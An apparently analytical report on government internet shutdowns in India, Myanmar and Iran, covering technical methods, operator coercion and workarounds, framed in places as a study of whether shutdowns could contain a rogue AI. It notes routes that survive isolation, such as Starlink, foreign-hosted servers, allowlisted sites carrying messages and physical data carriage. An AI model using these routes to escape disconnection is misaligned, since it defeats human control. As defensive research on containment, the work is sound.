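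For isolating something dangerous, an allowlist that blocks too much is safer than one that blocks too little, though it is a nuisance to residents. This one probably also let too much through. The orders prohibited VPNs, and the Jammu Kashmir Coalition reports police complaints against more than 200 users of social media and VPNs. That figure combines both groups and includes only people whom the police noticed, so it doesn't measure how common VPN use was. It does suggest that the filters alone weren't enough and that the government also relied on fear of prosecution, which would not restrain a rogue AI.

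The other workaround was to travel somewhere that still had internet access. Fixed connections still worked in Banihal, a mountain town just inside the Jammu region, and trains from Srinagar began running there again on 17 November 2019. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *No web, no jobs* describes thousands of Kashmiris regularly spending hours on a crowded train, the "Internet Express", to get online. Banihal had fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and six internet cafes, according to Dawn's *Internet trek* (2020), and the connection was very slow. The Quint followed Owais Ahmad, who travelled 500 kilometres over two days and spent 2,500 rupees trying to submit a scholarship application, but failed.

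For most people this was a very poor substitute for the internet, and Kashmir's chamber of commerce put business losses in the first five months at 178.78 billion rupees. But the trips show that during any regional shutdown, anyone who can carry a phone or a memory stick across the boundary can still exchange data with the rest of the world. The delay matters much less for a large file than for a conversation.

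### Manipur, 2023

Manipur, a state in India's north-east, had the longest Indian shutdown outside Kashmir. According to SFLC.in, the authorities cut the internet in two districts at the end of April 2023 and extended the shutdown statewide on 3 May, after communal violence broke out. SFLC.in puts the length at 200 days, although the dates it lists, 27 April to 18 October, span 174.

On 7 July Manipur's High Court ordered the government to restore broadband with certain safeguards and to draw up an allowlist of mobile numbers. This list would approve particular subscribers, whereas Kashmir's had let verified customers reach a few approved sites. Filtering by subscriber is simpler to build because the operator doesn't need to know which addresses each website depends on, but it gives no protection if an unauthorized user gains control of an approved connection.

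SFLC.in estimates that fewer than 4% of people had broadband, so reopening it left nearly everyone offline. The government lifted the shutdown on 23 September but restricted mobile internet again three days later. It did not revoke the orders for areas without violence until 3 December, when it also promised to limit future shutdowns to places directly affected by violence.

### Delhi, 2026

The Bhasin ruling gave courts a standard to apply, and the 2024 rules adopted its requirement that officials publish their orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) counts 428 shutdowns from 2020 onwards and finds that most of the state governments responsible still didn't publish the orders. In July 2026, operators received an order to suspend mobile internet around Jantar Mantar until six in the evening. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said that nobody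 had made the order public (Hindustan Times, *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar*, 2026).

The practice has also spread to the central government. In 2018 the telecom minister told parliament that the central home ministry had never used its power to suspend telecom services under the 2017 rules, according to the Press Trust of India's *MHA has not exercised its power to shut telecom services*. The ministry used that power in central Delhi in October 2026, after a political party called a protest against the chief election commissioner for 10 October. The Delhi police had refused permission for the protest and asked for a shutdown. The order suspended only mobile internet, within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, from 10 p.m. on 9 October until 10 p.m. the next day, according to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026). The home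 secretary also approved a suspension within 500 metres of each of eight other sites from noon on 10 October, as Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026) reports.

The legal challenge came too late to affect the shutdown, which had ended thirteen hours before *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported the petition on the morning of 11 October. The Supreme Court held a special hearing that Sunday on whether the authorities had defied its earlier orders, chiefly by closing metro stations. The home secretary apologised but denied wilful defiance, according to *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (Business Standard, 2026). In the same week, the government asked the court to let it suspend the internet again whenever this was necessary and the statutory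 safeguards were met.

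## Myanmar since 2021: night-time cuts, then mobile data, then whole regions

When Myanmar's military government shut down the internet in 2007, the country had only two providers, both controlled by the state. By 2021 it had four mobile operators, two of them foreign (Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar), and about a dozen internet providers. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* counts seven international gateways, three under the sea and four over land. Two weeks after seizing power on 1 February 2021, the army could still take nearly everyone offline at a set time, even though this network should have been harder to shut down than Egypt's.

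### The first week

The army first used force to take control. *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (Inquirer News, 2021) reports that employees at three firms showed Reuters photographs of severed cables and said armed soldiers had broken into data centres across the country at midnight. When staff at one data centre resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors. The Japan Times (2021) adds that soldiers cut some wires without knowing what they were for.

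The outage affected providers unevenly. *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* (Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues, 2021) combined IODA's signals with traffic data from Kentik, a network monitoring company. The outage began at 03:30 local time, and the number of address blocks visible in the routing tables fell from 695 to 376, a drop of 46%. Telenor and Ooredoo lost service first. MPT, the state operator, and Mytel, which the army partly owns, followed about three hours later and lost almost all connectivity. Two other providers, Frontiir and YTP, had no significant outage. Most service came back the same day.

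If the break-ins happened at midnight, the first large loss of connectivity came three and a half hours later. Egypt's providers, by contrast, withdrew most of their routes within twenty minutes. Padmanabhan and colleagues think the staggered timing shows that Myanmar had no central switch, and that each provider received its orders separately, or at least acted on them separately.

On Saturday 6 February, as protests grew, the army used a written order instead. The transport and communications ministry told all mobile operators to shut down their data networks but leave calls and text messages on, according to Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021). Most other providers went offline too. The monitoring group NetBlocks (2021) measured connectivity at 16% of normal levels from about 2 p.m. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the outage at 28 hours. Providers still went offline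 at somewhat different times, but most came back together.

Blocking individual sites was clumsier. On 5 February, the day the ministry ordered operators to block Twitter, a provider called Campana Mythic announced a range of Twitter's IP addresses as its own. It probably meant to discard its customers' Twitter traffic, but operators in Singapore and Vietnam accepted the false route and passed it on, so some Twitter users abroad lost access. Pakistan had made the same mistake with YouTube in 2008.

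### From nightly cuts to an allowlist

Most providers went offline together at 1 a.m. on 15 February and came back at 9 a.m. They did this 72 nights in a row, for a total of about 24 days without internet. NetBlocks put connectivity during these cuts at around 15% of normal, but Kentik recorded almost no traffic from users. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that routers and other equipment were answering IODA's probes while users had no connection. This could matter for isolating software, because a machine that answers a probe from abroad has a working connection in both directions.

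The army then cut the daytime internet in stages. It shut down mobile data on 15 March and public Wi-Fi on 18 March. On 1 April it ordered providers to suspend wireless broadband, which many homes used in place of a cable. That left only fixed lines, which according to Freedom House served between 0.5% and 5% of users. Frontier Myanmar's *Whitelisted internet takes Myanmar back to a 'dark age'* (2021) puts the remaining connections at around 500,000, in a country of 54 million people. IODA's signals didn't show the mobile cut, which the researchers could see only in Kentik's traffic data.

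Fixed lines stayed on overnight from 28 April, and mobile data returned in May with an allowlist. An MPT official told Frontier Myanmar that the ministry had sent operators a list of more than 1,000 approved sites and apps, and that the army had previously sent MPT hundreds of thousands of addresses to block, in batches at least twice a week. An allowlist is much shorter and doesn't need updating each time somebody sets up a new site. But operators applied the allowlist unevenly. An official at a foreign-backed operator said that many had gone back to allowing everything except Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Some VPNs also kept working.

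### Why the army spared fixed lines

The army never explained why it left fixed lines on during the day, but the pattern suggests it wanted to keep businesses running. A cut from one to nine in the morning disrupts protesters who organise at night and misses most of the working day. Few protesters had fixed lines, since a connection cost about $27 a month, more than most people could afford. The MPT official told Frontier Myanmar that if the government limited fibre the way it limited mobile internet, "our country will be destroyed".

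Companies also lobbied for access. Business groups jointly asked for an end to the disruptions days before the order against wireless broadband, according to Bangkok Post's *Myanmar internet blackout worsens*. Bank owners raised the problem with the central bank. Keeping the banks' own lines open had not been enough, because customers banked on their phones. When the army began unblocking services in late April, it started with banking apps. A source close to the telecoms regulator told KrASIA that the regulator allowed access to specific addresses for these apps so that banks could maintain essential services.

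Any government that wanted to disconnect an AI system would face similar pressure, because data centres use the kind of connection that Myanmar's army was least willing to cut. A server on a business line in Yangon would probably have been offline for eight hours a night and online the rest of the day.

### How the army made operators obey

At first, operators could object to orders and disclose them publicly. Telenor asked for every order in writing and assessed its legal basis, necessity and effect on human rights. Telenor's *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* lists a "forced" nationwide shutdown on the first day, followed by orders to block Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and particular addresses. The list stops on 14 February, hours before the nightly cuts began. Telenor says it had learned that further disclosures could have serious consequences for its staff's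 safety.

Telenor protested to the regulator about the mobile data cut in March, but the network stayed off. Four sources told Reuters that the authorities had warned Telenor and Ooredoo executives to keep quiet or lose their licences. Another industry source said firms obeyed because everyone knew that soldiers could come in with guns and cut the wires. Several people in the industry told Freedom House that the army's detention of business leaders in other sectors had probably also made telecoms companies more compliant.

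The army already had a stake in Mytel and took control of MPT after the coup, so it did not need to threaten all the operators. Together, the two companies had more than half of all mobile subscriptions and much of the infrastructure that other companies used.

Telenor agreed in July 2021 to sell its Myanmar business to the Lebanese company M1 Group for $105 million. It later said it was leaving mainly because staying would have meant activating equipment to intercept customers' communications, in breach of Norwegian and EU sanctions. Telenor said in February 2022 that, while the sale awaited approval, the authorities had refused to let some of its employees leave the country. The sale went through that March. A military-linked company, Shwe Byain Phyu, now holds the majority stake, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative.

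The army got better results by ordering providers to disconnect than by cutting cables itself. On 1 February, soldiers in the data centres produced a partial outage that spread over several hours. Two weeks later, most providers were switching themselves off on the hour. The earlier violence presumably helped by making the threat behind the orders believable. Having many private operators slowed the army for about two weeks, which is a long time in an emergency but gave users only brief protection.

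### Regional shutdowns with no end date

Myanmar had cut off whole regions before the coup. In June 2019 the civilian government shut down mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states at the army's request. About 1.4 million people there got 3G and 4G back in the first days after the coup, as the rest of the country was losing its connections.

The coup led to a civil war, and from 2022 the army imposed long shutdowns on areas where it was fighting or had lost control. Local officials timed some cuts to match troop movements, and the army used jamming devices ahead of operations. Access Now found that 80 townships, the districts that make up Myanmar's regions, still had restrictions in late 2023. Asia Democracy Chronicles' *Cut Off But Still Connected* puts the number at 131 by October 2025, including 28 of the 37 townships in Sagaing, a region in the north-west.

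Later counts of offline townships differ. In July 2026 a coalition of civil society groups put the figure at about 80 of 330, while Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) gives more than 40% in November. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than any real change. Some counts include partial blocks, and it is often unclear whether a township is offline because of an order or because fighting destroyed its masts.

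It is just as hard to tell when a shutdown has ended, because an announcement that it is over doesn't show that people have usable access. In Banmauk, a town in Sagaing, networks had gone on and off since 2023. Burma News International's *Banmauk Town sees mobile network restored after junta blocks communications* reports that phone calls came back one evening without mobile data. An official might call that a restoration, but residents still couldn't get online. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* lists other complications, such as damaged equipment, intermittent service and continuing government controls.

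These regional shutdowns have lasted far longer than the national night-time cuts, which the army gave up after ten weeks. The army probably has much less to lose from the regional ones, because the banks and head offices are mostly elsewhere and many of the people offline live in areas its opponents control. A government can apparently keep a region disconnected for years if it doesn't depend on that region's economy.

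### Radios, foreign SIM cards and satellite dishes

Near the border, a phone with a SIM card from a neighbouring country can connect to a mast on the other side. Myanmar's army has no authority over the foreign operator, but the signal reaches only a short way into the country. Offline messaging apps pass texts from phone to phone by Bluetooth without an operator, but they need a chain of phones close together. In Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink's Policy*, a community worker said that radio networks and local mesh networks, in which devices relay each other's traffic, could only be temporary substitutes for satellite internet.

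Radio can carry a short message the last few kilometres from one person with an internet connection to many people without one. *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, 2026) describes a resistance fighter in Sagaing whose phone received a message that a fighter jet had taken off. He shouted a warning into a walkie-talkie, and a network of loudspeakers carried it to a village that had no internet.

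People in these areas mostly use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, for full internet access. Starlink has also been important in Iran's shutdowns and the war in Ukraine. It is not licensed in Myanmar, so local resellers bought terminals in countries where it is, such as Malaysia and the Philippines, activated them there and brought them into Myanmar on a plan that allowed unlimited roaming. Fulcrum estimates that a terminal costs about $120 a month to run and can serve around 100 people.

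Civil society groups say that about 13 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, depend on Starlink. That looks high as a count of direct users. Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users peaked at 14% in summer 2025, according to estimates by the regional internet registry APNIC, reported in Digital Journal (2025). If a little under half the population was online, as in 2021, that would be about three million people. The larger figure may include people who benefit from a terminal without going online, such as patients at a clinic that uses one.

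### How scam compounds used Starlink

Businesses in about thirty fenced compounds along Myanmar's border with Thailand cheat people around the world with fake romances and investments. Chinese criminal groups control most of the compounds, in collusion with Myanmar militias. In a crackdown that began in February 2025, around 7,000 workers returned to their home countries and Thailand cut off the compounds' internet and power.

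An AFP investigation carried by TerraDaily found that Starlink dishes soon covered many of the roofs, with nearly 80 on a single building at KK Park, one of the largest compounds. Before February, Starlink had too little traffic to appear in APNIC's list of Myanmar's providers. On 26 June it became the country's most popular provider, according to Citizen Digital's *Starlink, utilised by Myanmar scam centres, sees usage fall nationwide* (2025), and it stayed there on most days until the end of September. Civilians in the war zones also used it, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from the compounds.

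A committee of the US Congress opened an investigation into Starlink's role in late July. On the morning of 16 October, users around Myawaddy, the main border town, lost their connections. In Mon News' *Starlink internet disrupted along Myawaddy border areas*, a reseller said customers could no longer restore service by changing a device's location or ID number, which suggests they had got round earlier restrictions this way. A few days later, Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, announced that SpaceX had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. She didn't say when, as The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes, but the October outage is consistent with her announcement.

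Myanmar's army had raided KK Park that same week and seized 30 sets of Starlink equipment. SpaceX remotely disabled more than eighty times as many. A Starlink terminal works only while SpaceX allows it onto its network, so the company can cut off a particular device anywhere in the world. The army could order the country's own operators to shut down, but Starlink had no licence it could threaten to revoke, so soldiers would have had to find and seize the dishes one compound at a time.

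SpaceX's cut seems to have taken effect in a morning, but it came eight months after Thailand's cuts and more than two months after Congress began asking questions. It was also incomplete. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability* cites reports that SpaceX missed some terminals at KK Park and another compound, and in November the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals at several locations. Starlink's share of Myanmar's users fell below 7% by 10 November. The decline had started at the end of September, however, and the army was demolishing parts of KK Park by then, so SpaceX's action may explain only some of it.

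The scam businesses survived. Some moved inland or split into smaller operations, and Fulcrum describes the industry as still growing quickly in 2026. Others moved into mountains south of Myawaddy that had no phone or internet service. There they at first paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht for a black-market Starlink terminal, compared with a normal price of about 30,000. When Starlink became unreliable in July 2026, they ran fibre-optic cable from Myawaddy through an active conflict zone, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. Disabling the terminals delayed the businesses and cost them money, but they could afford a replacement.

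### The wider Starlink cuts of 2026

In July 2026, SpaceX began to restrict roaming in general. A terminal now goes offline automatically after 30 days outside the country where its owner registered it. The only reason SpaceX gave was regulatory compliance, and the rules apply to clinics as well as scam compounds. On 17 July, 255 civil society groups asked the company to target the scammers instead. By October, more than 20% of the Starlink devices in Myanmar had lost service, according to figures from the free-speech group Athan reported by Radio Free Asia.

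Civilians in the war zones had no fibre to switch to. On 7 November 2026, aircraft bombed a school and nearby houses in a village in Sagaing's Kani township, killing eleven people, four of them children. A resident told Radio Free Asia that resistance forces had learned of the target and sent a warning online, but it didn't arrive in time because the village had lost its Starlink connection. About a month earlier, a similar warning had reached another village, where residents evacuated and there were no casualties.

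More than 120 Starlink terminals in Rakhine State, on the opposite side of the country from the scam compounds, have gone offline since 18 November, according to DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026). Most of the state has had no mobile or fixed-line internet since fighting broke out there in late 2023.

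## Iran, 2019 to 2026: from withdrawn routes to filtering at the national gateway

Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, so its government needed far fewer people to cooperate in a shutdown than Myanmar's army, which had to make several private operators comply before it could take the country offline at a set time. Iran imposed nationwide shutdowns in 2019, 2022 and 2025 and two more in 2026, the second of which lasted almost three months. In 2019 the government withdrew many of the country's routes, as Egypt had done, but by 2025 it was leaving the routes up and discarding traffic at the border, which made it much easier to keep chosen users and services online.

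### Two gateways and a domestic network

Iran has two international gateways. The older one belongs to the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences, which set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most other traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) notes that the institute's separate connection hasn't protected its users from censorship, and that the government controls all the major telecom operators in some way. Those operators get their foreign connections from TIC, so its engineers can cut them all off at once without the operators doing anything.

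The government has also spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which connects Iranian networks and services to each other. A payment from a phone in Shiraz to a bank's server in Tehran can travel over it without crossing an international gateway, so it can go through when the foreign links are down. This works only if every server the bank's app depends on is in Iran. The domestic network makes a long shutdown much easier for the government to bear.

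### From withdrawn routes to discarded traffic

In November 2019, protests broke out after the government announced a large rise in fuel prices, and the government shut down the internet for about six days. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used saved copies of the world's routing tables to calculate what share of Iran's IPv4 prefixes other networks could still see. The share was about 85% up to 17 November, then fell to 62.3% by 20 November and 54.7% a day later, when about 440 prefixes were missing. By 25 November it had recovered to 79.9%.

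Aceto and colleagues describe route withdrawal as the main method in 2019. But Iranian networks were still announcing more than half of the country's prefixes at the lowest point, when hardly anyone could get online. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) was probably also discarding traffic to many of those addresses. Providers seem to have used different methods, and the domestic network kept running.

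The next shutdown was much narrower. After Mahsa Amini died in police custody in September 2022, the authorities cut mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all, but left fixed lines on to limit the economic damage. Filterwatch, a project of the human rights organisation Miaan Group that monitors Iran's internet, found that fixed-line traffic rose during these nightly cuts, evidently because some people switched from mobile to fixed lines.

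Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count the 2022 shutdown as the first in Iran in which TIC discarded traffic without withdrawing routes. Their evidence for that year is weak because they checked the routing tables at about 03:30 Iran time, outside the curfew hours. IODA's continuous data show a small nightly dip in routes. The change of method is much clearer in June 2025.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and internet service became unreliable the same day. The Internet Society's *Limited internet in Iran* reports a near-total shutdown from 12:50 UTC on 18 June, with partial service restored on 21 June and full service on 25 June. The government said it was protecting the country from Israeli cyberattacks. It left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the national gateway, using false answers to domain-name lookups, an allowlist of protocols and deep packet inspection. International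 traffic fell by about 90%.

A research group was already testing Iran's filters from a rented server inside the country when this began. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues) reports that in early June Iran was blocking about 15% of 9,000 popular domains, its normal level. After the Israeli attack, QUIC, a newer protocol that browsers use for faster connections, stopped working entirely, as did almost all domain-name lookups sent over TCP rather than by the usual method. The server went offline between 13:10 and 14:00 UTC on 18 June and stayed unreachable for a week, although other networks began to recover on 21 June.

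The researchers suggest that long-term monitoring could have given warning of the shutdown. A single server can't show how widely the early blocks applied, but the filters changed several days before the main cut.

Some people still reached the global internet. Filterwatch says circumvention tools remained fairly effective in June 2025. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, also stayed reachable because one of its addresses was on the allowlist, and Iranians used it to exchange messages about the shutdown. It was presumably approved for programmers' use, but any site that lets people post text can also carry messages.

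### 8 January 2026

Protests over inflation and food prices began on 28 December 2025 and grew into demands for a change of regime. Local disruptions started the next day in Tehran and several other cities. Phones often showed a connection while apps failed to load. A drop in QUIC traffic was again an early sign. Late on 31 December, HTTP/3, which depends on QUIC, fell from as much as 40% of web requests on the mobile operator Irancell to 5%, according to Cloudflare's analysis of its own data in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026).

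On 8 January the protests expanded sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council directed TIC to shut down the internet, according to Filterwatch. The times below are in UTC, three and a half hours behind Iran.

TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42. Eight minutes later, Iranian networks were announcing 98.5% less IPv6 address space than before. Iran's shutdown thus began with IPv6, which Egypt's had missed. Few users would have noticed, because IPv6 made up only about 12% of the requests that Cloudflare received from human users in Iran and less than 1% of the inbound traffic that Kentik measured. Filterwatch thinks the government wanted to push traffic onto IPv4, which its inspection equipment handles better. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on the order of events.

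The main cut came almost five hours later. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 and dropped by nearly 90% in half an hour, about as fast as in Egypt. It took until 18:45 to get close to zero.

At 19:00 TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's state-owned Rostelecom. About 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space still stayed in the global routing tables, because TIC was discarding traffic at the gateway instead of withdrawing routes. Engineers could put a bank back online just by changing a rule at the gateway.

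This time the government also cut the domestic network, text messages, mobile calls and landlines. Filterwatch calls it arguably the most comprehensive communications shutdown in history. The evidence for the domestic shutdown comes mainly from people in Iran. IODA's probes got answers from only about 3% of the usual number of addresses, but they come from abroad and can't show whether two Iranian computers could reach each other. The accounts from Iran do fit the order in which service returned, starting with domestic text messages on 15 and 16 January.

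Filtering at the border does not stop a phone from reaching a server in the same city, so TIC needed the operators' help to cut domestic traffic. State control of the operators did not guarantee that every manager would comply. The authorities removed Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei. Public reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown, while industry insiders said he had disagreed about how to carry it out. His replacement has close ties to the defence ministry.

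The government reopened the network in stages. Newsrooms and selected businesses got connections from 16 January, and domestic shopping and ride-hailing apps were working again by the 17th. Google Search came back on 17 and 18 January, while most of the foreign internet stayed blocked. On 25 and 26 January, traffic returned and disappeared several times a day, which Filterwatch takes as a sign that engineers were adjusting the filters. A more lasting recovery began on the 27th, but by 12 February traffic had reached only 58.9% of its pre-shutdown level.

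Researchers disagree about when this shutdown ended because it gradually turned into an allowlist. Aceto and colleagues give 18 January, when the first signs of recovery appeared. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 25 January, and Anonymous and colleagues give 1 February.

### The wartime shutdown from 28 February

The United States and Israel began military strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the government disconnected the country again that day. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* reports that traffic on the three main operators fell in two stages, dropping suddenly at about 07:00 UTC and reaching nearly zero at about noon.

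Smaller networks went offline at different times. Mobinnet, an internet provider that normally accounted for about 1% of Iran's requests to Cloudflare, kept some service until about 10:45 UTC and accounted for up to 45% of those that remained. Nobody has explained why it lasted longer. The provider Respina also withdrew the routes of more than twenty small networks for 26 hours, but these routes covered only about 3% of Iran's announced addresses.

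This cut took roughly five hours from start to finish, compared with two and a quarter hours for IPv4 in January. However, it did much less damage to daily life because the domestic network kept running with little disruption. State-linked media published lists of services that still worked, including maps, messaging apps, video sites and government offices. People in Iran could call abroad, but calls from abroad were blocked.

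In January the government started restoring services after about a week, as business losses mounted, but in spring it kept the foreign internet blocked for almost three months. The war probably made it more willing to do this, but working domestic services must also have helped it keep the block in place. The domestic network also needed repairs during the war. Simultaneous failures at several providers on 1 March suggested damage to shared cables, power supplies or other equipment.

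Sources give the length of this shutdown as either 86 or 88 days. Sources that count from 28 February use traffic data, which show the collapse within hours. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used data from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet daily for hosts, or addresses where a device answers. When a host stops answering, Censys marks it for removal but can keep it on its list for up to 72 hours. On 28 February, the number of newly marked hosts was about four times the usual level. On 1 March, 99.1% of all Iranian hosts were marked, so the researchers chose that day as the start.

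The blackout is better dated from 28 February than from 1 March, since traffic was already close to zero on the afternoon of 28 February. It lasted 88 days, counting both that day and the day of the reopening, 26 May. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a review of Iranian posts on X, quotes a user who called it the 88-day blackout. A start on 1 March puts the reopening 86 days later.

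### What the scans found

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka studied both shutdowns of 2026 by comparing daily Censys counts of Iranian hosts with routing tables. Starting in April, they also sent test packets from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one fixed address in each of 4,417 Iranian prefixes.

Before the shutdowns, Censys could see about 935,000 Iranian hosts. In late March and early April it could see 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% as many. The lowest count was 9,873 on 18 March, and only about 3,700 of those hosts were still responding. The count includes servers and routers, so it doesn't measure the share of Iranians who were online.

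The routing tables barely changed during either shutdown. Networks announced between 80% and 88% of Iran's prefixes throughout, which is the normal range because some Iranian address space is never announced abroad.

For weeks, only about 2% of the tested addresses had been reachable. On 26 May, this rose to about 10.5% within about 18 hours, and roughly 430 prefixes changed for all five servers. A single decision at the gateway would explain such an abrupt change well. The 10.5% is a poor measure of how much of Iran reconnected, because many of the tested addresses may never have had a device that would answer. For the same reason, the lack of a reply from any one address proves little. The tests also can't distinguish packets discarded by TIC's routers from packets blocked by a firewall.

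The host counts were misleading too. After both reopenings, Censys reported more than three million Iranian hosts, about 3.6 times as many as before the shutdowns. Nearly 90% of them answered on a single port that few had used before. The researchers queried every address in twenty of the affected blocks and got the same 46-byte reply each time, even from addresses that can't belong to a device. They concluded that equipment at the national gateway was forging the replies, though its purpose is unclear.

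Forged answers also explain why the number of visible hosts rose from 11,000 to 73,000 between early April and mid-May. The share of reachable addresses in the researchers' own tests had not changed, although the rise looked like a gradual recovery.

Some of the hosts that seemed to survive the shutdown had never depended on TIC's gateway. The researchers looked for hosts that were visible on at least 12 of the 14 days they studied during the deepest part of the shutdown, and checked whether routes to their networks passed through Iran's gateways. These are the six networks with the most such hosts:

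| Network | Hosts that stayed visible | Share of routes through Iran's gateways |
|---|---:|---:|
| MCCI, a mobile operator | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, a hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud, a cloud company | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea, which runs video sites | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1, a foreign network that location databases place in Iran | 512 | 0% |
| Telecommunication Company of Iran | 418 | 100% |

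Most of MCCI's hosts were equipment that runs its mobile network, so they don't show that its customers were online. Foreign users reached ArvanCloud almost entirely through servers abroad. Five of SabaIdea's fifteen prefixes were on a foreign delivery network and stayed reachable, while the other ten went through TIC and were subject to the shutdown. A government can't cut off a service that already runs on servers abroad, even if it controls every cable at its border. Of the roughly 7,150 hosts that the study lists as still visible, nearly a quarter were in networks that used Iran's gateways little or not at all.

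### Who stayed online

The government kept some people connected through "white SIM cards", which give approved users unfiltered access to the global internet. Filterwatch says these were cut too at the start of the January shutdown. But it also cites a finding by the fact-checking group Factnameh that Fars News, Tasnim and other outlets close to the state posted on Telegram and X without interruption. Mohammad Marandi, a professor and government adviser, gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters at the height of the shutdown. Any cut to privileged access was evidently brief or incomplete.

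Access sometimes seemed to depend on political loyalty. The Telegram channel of Hassan Khomeini's office resumed on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests. Merchants could apply for access through the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where they had to show identification in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a promise not to misuse the connection.

The government approved particular services for the general public. Aceto and colleagues report that the list after the January shutdown included Google, Bing, Gmail, Outlook, the main app stores, GitHub, Google Maps and ChatGPT. People could reach Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X only through circumvention tools. The government had blocked most of the web but reopened ChatGPT, a foreign AI service, presumably because businesses and students found it useful.

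Operators also sold access. During the war, MCCI offered packages that reportedly kept working through the shutdown, and VPN developers found the hidden codes for buying them. A separate "Pro Internet" plan required a business licence and started with 500 users. According to Filterwatch, it cost 8,000 tomans (about five US cents) per gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic and five times as much for sites that Iran normally blocks. The police sent everyone else text messages warning that repeated connections to the international internet could lead to a blocked phone line and prosecution.

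The official reason for these restrictions was security, but some officials disputed it. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* quotes an official named Sarafraz, who said that some of the worst cyberattacks on Iran had happened during shutdowns and that shutdowns had not prevented the United States and Israel from assassinating scores of officials.

Poor connections may also affect people more than software. Aceto and colleagues found that in the first days of January, before the nationwide cut, the traffic Cloudflare classified as human had fallen to about 35% of its peak. From 2 January, bots made up a growing share of traffic. The researchers think unreliable connections frustrated people into giving up but affected automated programs less.

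This evidence is suggestive at best. The bots' share could have grown because people were using the internet less, and 2 January was a national holiday. Cloudflare's software, which classifies the traffic, can also mistake bots for people or people for bots. The finding concerns slow, unstable connections, so it doesn't show that bots could get through the near-total cut on 8 January.

### Starlink and other workarounds

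Ordinary VPNs need an internet connection, so most stopped working in January. Aceto and colleagues say that no tool that relied on the normal network could have worked during the shutdown. Filterwatch collected reports that a few proxy services had minor success and that people shared the settings even in comments under state-approved news articles. Working connections were scarce and expensive. One user quoted by Digital Impact Lab remembered turning on a VPN for a minute, loading as many posts as possible, and turning it off to save a five-gigabyte allowance. The user sometimes went four or five days without internet to afford the next allowance.

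Starlink was the main way to get a full connection without TIC. Civil rights organisations had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests, and in January the company made the service free there. Fifty thousand is very few for a country of about 92 million people.

Some owners of satellite terminals set up home servers that let friends and relatives elsewhere in the country use their connection. Filterwatch estimates that this could multiply a terminal's reach by up to twenty. If all 50,000 terminals had served twenty people each, a million Iranians would have been online, or about 1% of the population. The real number may have been lower, since one of the main sharing tools had only a little over 600 downloads in a month.

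These home servers worked over the domestic network, which the government kept running after 28 February. This protected banks and shops, but it also let Starlink owners pass the foreign internet on to people without a dish. The January shutdown had at first closed this route as well.

An official claim suggests a larger role for Starlink. In June 2026 the communications minister said that traffic over Starlink and border networks had equalled traffic through the official gateway, according to Digiato's *وزیر ارتباطات* (2026). This is quite possible if he meant the months of the shutdown, because the gateway was carrying very little then, but it would be hard to believe of normal times.

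The government tried to jam Starlink's signal. Heavy interference began on about 11 January, and users in some areas lost up to 80% of packets at times. Elsewhere it had little or no effect. At 80% loss, a user would struggle to make a call but might still send a short message after repeated tries. In early March, Filterwatch reported no direct jamming of Starlink over the previous two days. Interference with satellite navigation continued throughout the country but hardly affected the terminals.

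Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the National Cyberspace Center, said in October that Iran had cut Starlink connections in January while testing a new technology. Haqqin.az's *Иран нацелился на Starlink* (2026) adds that he offered to share the technology with allied countries. The measurements support the weaker claim that Iran badly disrupted Starlink in some places some of the time. APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026) reports that Aghamiri also said Starlink would be a legitimate target if anyone used it for military purposes.

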